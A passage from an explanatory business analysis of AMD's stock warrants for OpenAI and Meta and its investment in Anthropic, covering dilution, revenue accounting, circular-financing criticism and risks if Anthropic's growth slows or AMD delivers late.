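The warrants are still very large compared with the price of the hardware. AMD's revenue from OpenAI could be about $17 billion per gigawatt, based on the estimate used earlier for Anthropic's order. At $484 a share, OpenAI's fully vested warrant would be worth about three-quarters of what it pays for the chips, and at $600, nearly all of it. If the $60 billion reported for Meta is right, Meta's AMD shares would already be worth more than all the chips it has to buy to earn them.

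AMD would not be giving the chips away, though. Its share price has risen partly because investors expect these customers to buy, and AMD designed the price targets so that it would hand over the last shares only after its shareholders had made large gains. Those shareholders would still have gained more from the same sales without the warrants.

### Why a warrant costs AMD more than an investment

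When OpenAI or Meta exercises a warrant, AMD issues new shares for almost nothing. AMD spends no cash, but its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company, which investors call dilution.

AMD has about 1.64 billion shares, according to Colliander. If both warrants vest in full, AMD will issue another 320 million, bringing the total to 1.96 billion. A shareholder who owned 1% of AMD before would own about 0.84% afterwards, and OpenAI and Meta together would own about 16%. The two companies would have paid AMD $3.2 million for shares worth about $155 billion.

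That market value could overstate the cost slightly. At $484 a share, AMD's existing shares are worth $794 billion. If investors had ignored the warrants completely, issuing 320 million shares for almost nothing would spread that $794 billion over 1.96 billion shares and lower the price to about $405. Each warrant would then be worth $64.8 billion, or $10.8 billion per gigawatt. Investors have known about the warrants for months and have presumably allowed for at least some of them, so the cost per gigawatt should be between $10.8 billion and $12.9 billion.

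AMD's investment in Anthropic does not change the number of AMD shares, because AMD pays cash for Anthropic shares that it can later sell. In November it paid the same price as the public, so it gave Anthropic money but no discount. The cost to AMD depends on how Anthropic's share price changes afterwards.

Suppose AMD invests the full $5 billion at market prices. If Anthropic's shares then lose half their value, AMD loses $2.5 billion, or $1.25 billion per gigawatt. If Anthropic fails completely, AMD loses $2.5 billion per gigawatt, less than a fifth of the $12.9 billion for a warrant. If the shares double, AMD makes $5 billion. With a warrant, AMD can't get its shares back or profit from a stake in the customer.

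The $12.9 billion and $2.5 billion figures are therefore not directly comparable. For OpenAI and Meta, most of their $12.9 billion would be a gain, because they pay almost nothing for the shares. Anthropic receives $2.5 billion but gives up shares of about the same value. Its real benefit is having a willing investor, which is worth much less than $2.5 billion to a company that can easily sell shares to others.

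AMD's contract with OpenAI supports treating the warrant as a price cut. The companies agreed to treat the arrangement as "a sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes, and described the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement. Nothing comparable is known about the Anthropic investment, but the supply contract that contains it isn't public.

The warrants have also started to reduce AMD's reported profit. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD recorded a $1.1 billion charge for them, or 66 cents a share, even though it paid no cash and issued no shares. Colliander explains that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, based mainly on its share price, so the charge grows when the share price rises. Hu told analysts that she expected the quarterly revaluations to increase.

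AMD leaves this charge out of its adjusted earnings, which were $2.09 a share in the quarter, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules. In both the OpenAI and the Meta announcements, Hu forecast that the deal would add to adjusted earnings per share. That forecast could be correct and still give shareholders too favourable a picture, because adjusted earnings exclude a large part of what AMD is giving its customers. The new shares will lower adjusted earnings per share too, but only once AMD includes them in its share count.

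### How strongly each form of equity ties the customer to AMD

The warrants give OpenAI and Meta a strong reason to keep buying from AMD rather than switch to another supplier before the sixth gigawatt. If the six tranches are equal, a customer would receive 26.7 million shares for the final gigawatt, worth $16 billion at the $600 target share price. That could cover most of what it pays AMD for that gigawatt.

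Anthropic has much less to lose than OpenAI or Meta by stopping its purchases early. At most it would forgo AMD's remaining $2.5 billion, and it could sell the shares AMD would have bought to someone else. The investment is a weak incentive to complete the order, so AMD has to rely more on the quality of its chips, Anthropic's need for computing power and any minimum purchase the contract requires.

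OpenAI and Meta gain when AMD's shares rise, so they have a reason to help AMD succeed, for example by improving its software in ways that attract other buyers. Anthropic has no known stake in AMD. AMD's stake in Anthropic, about 0.23%, gives AMD a modest reason to deliver on time and perhaps to favor Anthropic if supplies run short.

### Why did AMD invest in Anthropic instead of giving it a warrant?

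AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta work out at about 26.7 million shares per gigawatt. To offer Anthropic the same terms for 2 gigawatts, AMD would have had to give it a warrant for 53.3 million shares, worth $25.8 billion at $484 each. AMD's executives have not publicly explained why Anthropic got an investment instead, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

AMD's stronger position is the best-supported explanation. Its revenue was $9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when AMD (2025) listed the new OpenAI deal among its recent successes. It reached $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and AMD (2026) reported that data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year. By July 2026 AMD also had two customers with agreements for up to 6 gigawatts each and was about to launch Helios.

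Winning OpenAI and Meta probably made later customers easier to attract. ABI Research, a technology research firm, calls them "lighthouse" customers, meaning that their choice of AMD could persuade others to follow. A company deciding whether to trust AMD's software in 2025 had little evidence that a leading AI developer would use it at this scale, whereas Anthropic could see two doing so and had already used AMD's previous GPU itself.

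The Meta deal counts against the simplest version of this argument. AMD already had OpenAI as a prominent customer by February 2026, yet it gave Meta a warrant for the same number of shares in exchange for the same number of gigawatts. One such customer evidently wasn't enough to end the need for warrants. Meta may also have had more to offer than Anthropic, because it was buying CPUs, helping to design the rack and committing to several generations of GPUs. There is solid evidence that AMD's business had improved, but it is an inference that this changed the terms for Anthropic.

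The smaller order explains part of the difference. AMD had less reason to give away its shares for 2 gigawatts of one chip generation than for 6 gigawatts over several. But size alone would suggest a smaller warrant, and it doesn't explain why AMD chose to buy Anthropic's shares.

Oracle's order is some evidence that a deal's size affects whether AMD offers a warrant or investment. In October 2025, the same month that AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, Oracle and AMD announced an initial deployment of 50,000 MI450 GPUs, starting in the third quarter of 2026. There is no report of a related warrant or investment. At 72 GPUs and 246 kilowatts per rack, the order would fill about 694 racks and use about 171 megawatts, less than a tenth of Anthropic's 2-gigawatt maximum.

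Oracle is an imperfect comparison because it rents computing power to other companies, including OpenAI. If OpenAI used some of these GPUs, they might count towards its purchases under the warrant. In that case, AMD would still have attached equity to the GPUs, but OpenAI would receive it instead of Oracle.

Anthropic's need for cash is a weaker explanation. An investment provides money early, whereas a warrant pays out only after the customer has bought chips. Anthropic had large bills, but it also had many willing investors, and $5 billion is small compared with its commitments. The original investment was also staged, with payments that depended on installing hardware from 2027 onwards. Anthropic would have had little reason to accept those terms if it had badly needed AMD's cash in July.

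Anthropic's need for capacity is a better explanation, given its shortage in the first half of 2026. A customer short of capacity has less power to demand a discount, especially when the supplier can sell its chips to others. Colliander reports that Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that incentives had played a part in some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If he is right, AMD could expect to sell chips to Anthropic without giving it stock. But OpenAI was also short of capacity in 2025 and still got a warrant, so this explanation works best combined with AMD's stronger position.

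Anthropic and OpenAI may also have followed the pattern of their deals with other suppliers. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all sell or rent computing hardware to Anthropic and have invested in it. By contrast, Colliander reports that Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google rights to buy Marvell shares. Smaller chip companies seem more willing to offer their own stock to win large orders, while Nvidia, the market leader, buys stock in its customers.

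AMD's behaviour since July suggests that it is moving towards Nvidia's approach. In October 2026 it agreed to buy $1 billion of Meta's shares, on top of the warrant it had already given Meta, while Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion. Meta had no obvious need for AMD's money, since investors had asked for about five times as many shares as were on offer in the common-stock part of the sale, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina. AMD may therefore have invested because it now sees owning shares in its largest customers as worthwhile. Two investments in four months are too few to establish a policy. Another gigawatt-scale customer would be a better test, especially one as large as OpenAI or Meta that could ask for a warrant.

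## Is AMD paying for its own sales?

AMD is paying for its own sales to a small extent. Its maximum investment of $5 billion is about 15% of the roughly $33 billion it could earn from the full order, so Anthropic has to find most of the money elsewhere. AMD also paid the public price for the shares it bought in November, so it probably didn't give Anthropic a hidden discount on the chips. The criticism applies more strongly to the warrants AMD gave OpenAI and Meta, and to Anthropic's suppliers as a group.

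### The case against the deal

On the day of the announcement, Reuters called the deal the latest "so-called circular deal", in which a chipmaker invests in one of its biggest customers. The best-known criticisms of such deals were about earlier ones. In October 2025, after AMD promised OpenAI a warrant, the short seller Jim Chanos asked why sellers kept subsidising buyers if demand for computing was supposedly infinite. A month later Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that real demand from end users was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all their customers.

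A simplified example shows why this worries them. Suppose AMD buys $100 million of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic spends the money on racks that cost AMD $45 million to make. AMD reports $100 million of revenue and $55 million of gross profit. Buying the shares doesn't reduce its profit, because they count as an asset. But the $100 million AMD received was its own cash, so overall it has spent $45 million making racks and received Anthropic shares in return. If the shares are worth $100 million, AMD has gained $55 million. If they turn out to be worth $30 million, it has lost $15 million on a sale that it reported as profitable.

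Such sales can also make demand look stronger than it is. AMD told investors in November that it expected revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. AMD is on course for about $52 billion in 2026, so that growth would bring 2027 revenue to about $94 billion. If Anthropic took half a gigawatt of chips in 2027, it would provide about $8.5 billion, a fifth of the growth. Investors who value AMD on that growth would want to know how much of it was funded by AMD's own money.

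The last part of the charge is that a customer's financial trouble also hurts the supplier that funded it. In the late 1990s Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to young telecoms companies that bought its products. When many of them failed after 2000, Lucent lost the loans and the customers at once. AMD could likewise lose an order and see its Anthropic shares fall for the same reason.

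### The reply

AMD and Anthropic both cite customer demand. Anthropic's Tom Brown told Reuters in July that access to computing power was central to "meeting demand from our customers". AMD's executives said in November that customers wanted more chips than the company could supply.

On its own, AMD's answer makes Chanos's question harder to answer, since a company that can sell everything it makes has no reason to pay its customers. A better reply is that buying shares at the market price isn't much of a subsidy. Anthropic gave up shares worth about as much as the cash it received, and it could have sold them to someone else. This is a good defence of the November purchase, but it doesn't apply to the warrants for OpenAI and Meta.

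Burry's argument fits Anthropic poorly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it about twice what it spent on computing. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Some of that revenue comes from companies that also supply Anthropic, including AMD, which has promised to adopt Claude widely. AMD's spending on Claude is undisclosed but probably small relative to Anthropic's revenue. If AMD spent 5% of its quarterly research budget of $2.5 billion on Claude, that would be about 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

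Anthropic also had many other investors. Before the public offering, SiliconANGLE reported that institutional backers had put more than $90 billion into the company since the start of the year. Anthropic then kept about $117 billion from the offering and the private placement. AMD's $2.5 billion is just over 1% of the combined total.

The main question is whether Anthropic would have bought AMD's chips without the investment. It probably would have bought at least some, because it already used AMD's previous GPU and was short of capacity. In May, Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, so AMD's 2 gigawatts were part of a much wider search for computing power. Lisa Su also told analysts that one Anthropic engineer, working with Claude, had got the company's latest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend. AMD's investment may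 still have helped it win a larger order or a better price.

### The investment against the order

The table compares AMD's money with its likely revenue. All but the second row use the earlier estimate of about $17 billion per gigawatt.

| Case | AMD's investment | AMD's revenue from Anthropic | Investment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | $5.0 billion | $33 billion | 15% |
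| Full order at the lowest plausible price | $5.0 billion | $20 billion | 25% |
| First gigawatt only | $2.5 billion | $17 billion | 15% |
| Anthropic stops at 400 megawatts | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 37% |

The last row is the least favorable case for AMD, and it is possible only because AMD paid half the money before the large deployment began. Anthropic has to take about 150 megawatts of hardware, or some 600 racks, before AMD's sales exceed the $2.5 billion it has already invested. Until then, one could fairly say that AMD has put in more than it has received, leaving aside sales of older chips.

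Anthropic hardly depends on AMD's cash. The $117 billion it kept in November would cover the full AMD order three and a half times, but much of that money already has other uses. Zinner reported $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year, about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. To pay them, Anthropic needs to keep growing or spend some of its investors' money.

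The charge that the funding is circular looks stronger when all the suppliers are counted together. Anthropic says it raised $26.0 billion from the seven companies in the private placement and $91.6 billion, before fees, from the public offering, so the seven supplied about 22% of the total. Zinner points out that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The other 78% of the money came from buyers in the public offering, most of whom did not sell chips.

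Broadcom's support is a much clearer case of a supplier financing its customer. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Anthropic would owe about $125.2 billion in rent over five years under its lease with Broadcom. If the $42 billion of notes that Rijo described cover the same lease, Anthropic could put off paying about a third of that rent. Broadcom would then be lending Anthropic the money to pay Broadcom, whereas AMD is buying shares it can sell to someone else.

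Outside lenders have relied heavily on such support. Broadcom backed 87% of the loan for Anthropic's TPUs. The unprotected $4.5 billion is evidence that investors will lend on the strength of Anthropic's own prospects, but it is a small part of the total. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing, at least if established suppliers are willing to carry part of the risk. A critic could accept that conclusion and still object to suppliers carrying that risk.

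### When does a payment to a customer reduce revenue?

Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, a seller normally deducts payments to a customer from its sales. If AMD sold racks for $100 million and paid the buyer $10 million, it would report $90 million of revenue. The exception is a payment for something separate that the customer supplies. If AMD paid Anthropic $10 million for Claude subscriptions worth that much, it could still report the full $100 million. If the subscriptions were worth only $6 million, the other $4 million would count as a discount, and AMD would report $96 million.

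The same logic applies to shares. AMD paid $83 each for the 30.1 million shares it bought, so it would have to deduct something from revenue only if they were worth less than that. The table shows how much AMD would have overpaid at several lower values and compares that amount with its estimated revenue from the first gigawatt.

| Value of one share | AMD's overpayment | Share of first-gigawatt revenue |
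|---|---|---|
| $83 or more | None | None |
| $70, the bottom of the expected price range | $392 million | 2.3% |
| $58.90, the price in the previous funding round | $726 million | 4.3% |
| Nothing | $2.5 billion | 15% |

The evidence favours the first row. Public investors bought $93.5 billion of shares at the same $83, and the stock ended slightly above that price on the day AMD completed its purchase. The shares AMD bought might be worth slightly less than public ones because AMD can't yet sell them freely. A 5% discount for that would be $125 million, less than 1% of the estimated revenue from the first gigawatt.

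Public investors' willingness to buy at $83 is good evidence of the market value, though it doesn't show that Anthropic will justify that value in the long run. They could have refused to buy at that price, and they put in more than three times as much money as the suppliers. The suppliers may still have helped to keep the price up, because they had agreed to invest fixed sums at whatever price the offering set.

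How AMD accounts for its remaining $2.5 billion depends on the price it pays for the shares, which has not been disclosed. If it pays the market price, there should again be no deduction. If the contract obliged AMD to pay more than the shares were worth, the excess would be a discount on its chips. A right to buy below the market price would have the opposite effect, because Anthropic would in substance be paying AMD partly in underpriced shares.

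These rules settle only part of the dispute. An accountant checks whether AMD overpaid for the shares, but critics also want to know whether Anthropic would have ordered the chips without the investment. AMD can pay a fair price for shares and still use the purchase to win a sale.

### What AMD's accounts show

AMD's published results do not yet show how it will treat the purchase, which took place in the fourth quarter. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) listed the 2-gigawatt deployment and the software collaboration among its highlights but left out its commitment to invest up to $5 billion, which it had announced two weeks earlier. The omission does not affect the accounts, but anyone who read only the highlights would have learned about the order and not the investment in the customer.

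AMD also excludes gains and losses on long-term investments from its adjusted earnings. In the second quarter, it excluded a net gain of $483 million. If AMD treats its Anthropic shares the same way, its adjusted earnings will include the profit on racks sold to Anthropic but exclude any gain or loss on the shares. This isn't biased in itself, since gains are excluded as well as losses, but earnings under standard accounting rules are a better test of the circular-financing charge because they include results from both the sales and the shares.

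The warrants for OpenAI and Meta are harder to defend as fair exchanges, because AMD receives almost nothing for its shares. A US company normally treats such stock as a discount, valuing it when granted and deducting that value from revenue as the customer buys. At AMD's share price in October 2025, the stock in OpenAI's warrant was worth up to $5.8 billion per gigawatt. Deducting all of that from $17 billion of sales would leave about $11 billion. The real deduction would be smaller, because the share-price targets make the warrant less valuable than the shares it covers.

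The $1.1 billion charge AMD reported for the warrants in the third quarter seems to work differently, because it depends on AMD's current share price. The charge appears to be new, since AMD's second-quarter comparison of standard and adjusted earnings has no line for customer warrants. AMD may be treating at least part of the warrants as a liability that it must revalue each quarter, but it is unclear whether the company also deducts anything from revenue.

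### How investors and analysts judged the deal

AMD's shares rose 2.4% on 22 July, Reuters reported. At a price of $450 and with about 1.64 billion shares, that would add almost $18 billion to AMD's value, more than three times its maximum investment. One day's move is weak evidence of what investors thought of the deal, especially with AMD's Helios launch due the next day. But it shows why critics worry about the incentives, because a chipmaker can gain far more from the market's response to an order than it pays to help win it.

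Morningstar called the partnership "a clear net positive" but kept its estimate of AMD's fair value at $450 a share because the expected sales already fitted its forecast. It thought the shares, which had more than doubled in 2026, were modestly overvalued. Its description of the $5 billion as "some consideration" to a customer supports part of the charge that the deal is circular. But Morningstar preferred the investment to the earlier warrants, which dilute AMD's shareholders. It suggested that the smaller order and the cost of the investment might have limited the shares' rise.

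Jacob Bourne of Emarketer told Reuters that each such win "deepens AMD's credibility as the number-two to Nvidia". On this view, AMD gains more than the profit on the racks, because Anthropic's choice may persuade other companies to try AMD's chips. That could justify some spending to win the order, but suppliers also subsidise prominent customers for this reason.

AMD's shares fell in August after its second-quarter results because it planned to spend more on capital projects than investors had expected, according to S&P Global. AMD then raised $4.75 billion in its largest dollar bond sale. Stanciuc (2026), in *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*, noted that the sale came weeks after the commitment to Anthropic. There is no evidence that AMD borrowed specifically to fund its customer, although the amount raised is close to the $5 billion it may invest. AMD could already afford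 the full investment, and it also needed money for capital spending and for inventories of parts and finished chips, which had reached $11.5 billion by the end of the third quarter.

The November purchase seems to have had little effect on AMD's share price. The shares jumped more than 13% on Monday 9 November, after the investment bank Oppenheimer upgraded AMD and set a target of $600, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic did not name AMD as a buyer until the next day, so the purchase is unlikely to explain the jump. On Wednesday the shares opened at $515.21, up 1.3%. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase was 0.3% of its value at that price, about $845 billion.

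### If Anthropic's growth slows

Slower growth at Anthropic would probably hurt AMD much more through lost orders than through its Anthropic shares. Suppose Anthropic cancels the second gigawatt and its share price halves from $83. AMD would lose about $1.25 billion on the shares it bought in November and about $17 billion of expected sales. At the 55% gross margin AMD forecast for the fourth quarter, those sales would have earned about $9 billion in gross profit, seven times the loss on the shares. The margin on AI racks may be lower, but the lost order would still hurt more.

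Anthropic's order from AMD could be among the first it cuts, because AMD has announced no minimum purchase like those in Anthropic's cloud contracts. Even if Anthropic must buy the first gigawatt, it may be able to drop the second. AMD could keep the remaining $2.5 billion of its investment if Anthropic missed the milestones, but that would be small compensation for losing half the order.

For now, AMD could probably sell the unwanted racks to other customers, because they want more than it can make. That would be much harder in a general slump, when OpenAI, Meta and the cloud companies might all be cutting back at once. AMD's position would then most resemble Lucent's. A lease backstop, if AMD has given one, would make the slump worse for AMD, which might have to pay Anthropic's rent just as it lost Anthropic's orders.

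Being able to sell the shares protects AMD only if it sells before the price falls. Its 30.1 million shares are less than 3% of the 1.127 billion sold in the public offering, so the market could probably absorb them easily. But AMD generally can't sell them on the open market until about May 2027, and by the time Anthropic cut an order, other investors might already have noticed the slowdown and pushed the price down.

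### If AMD delivers late

A late delivery by AMD would first reduce its revenue and leave Anthropic with less computing power to sell. Anthropic could turn to its other suppliers, but probably not quickly, because other companies are also short of memory chips and packaging. If the delay lasted long enough to slow Anthropic's growth, AMD's shares in Anthropic could lose value.

The milestones also do little to encourage AMD to deliver on time. If AMD delivers its racks late, Anthropic reaches the milestones late, and AMD can keep its remaining $2.5 billion for longer. Anthropic would need separate penalties in the supply contract for that, and neither company has disclosed any.
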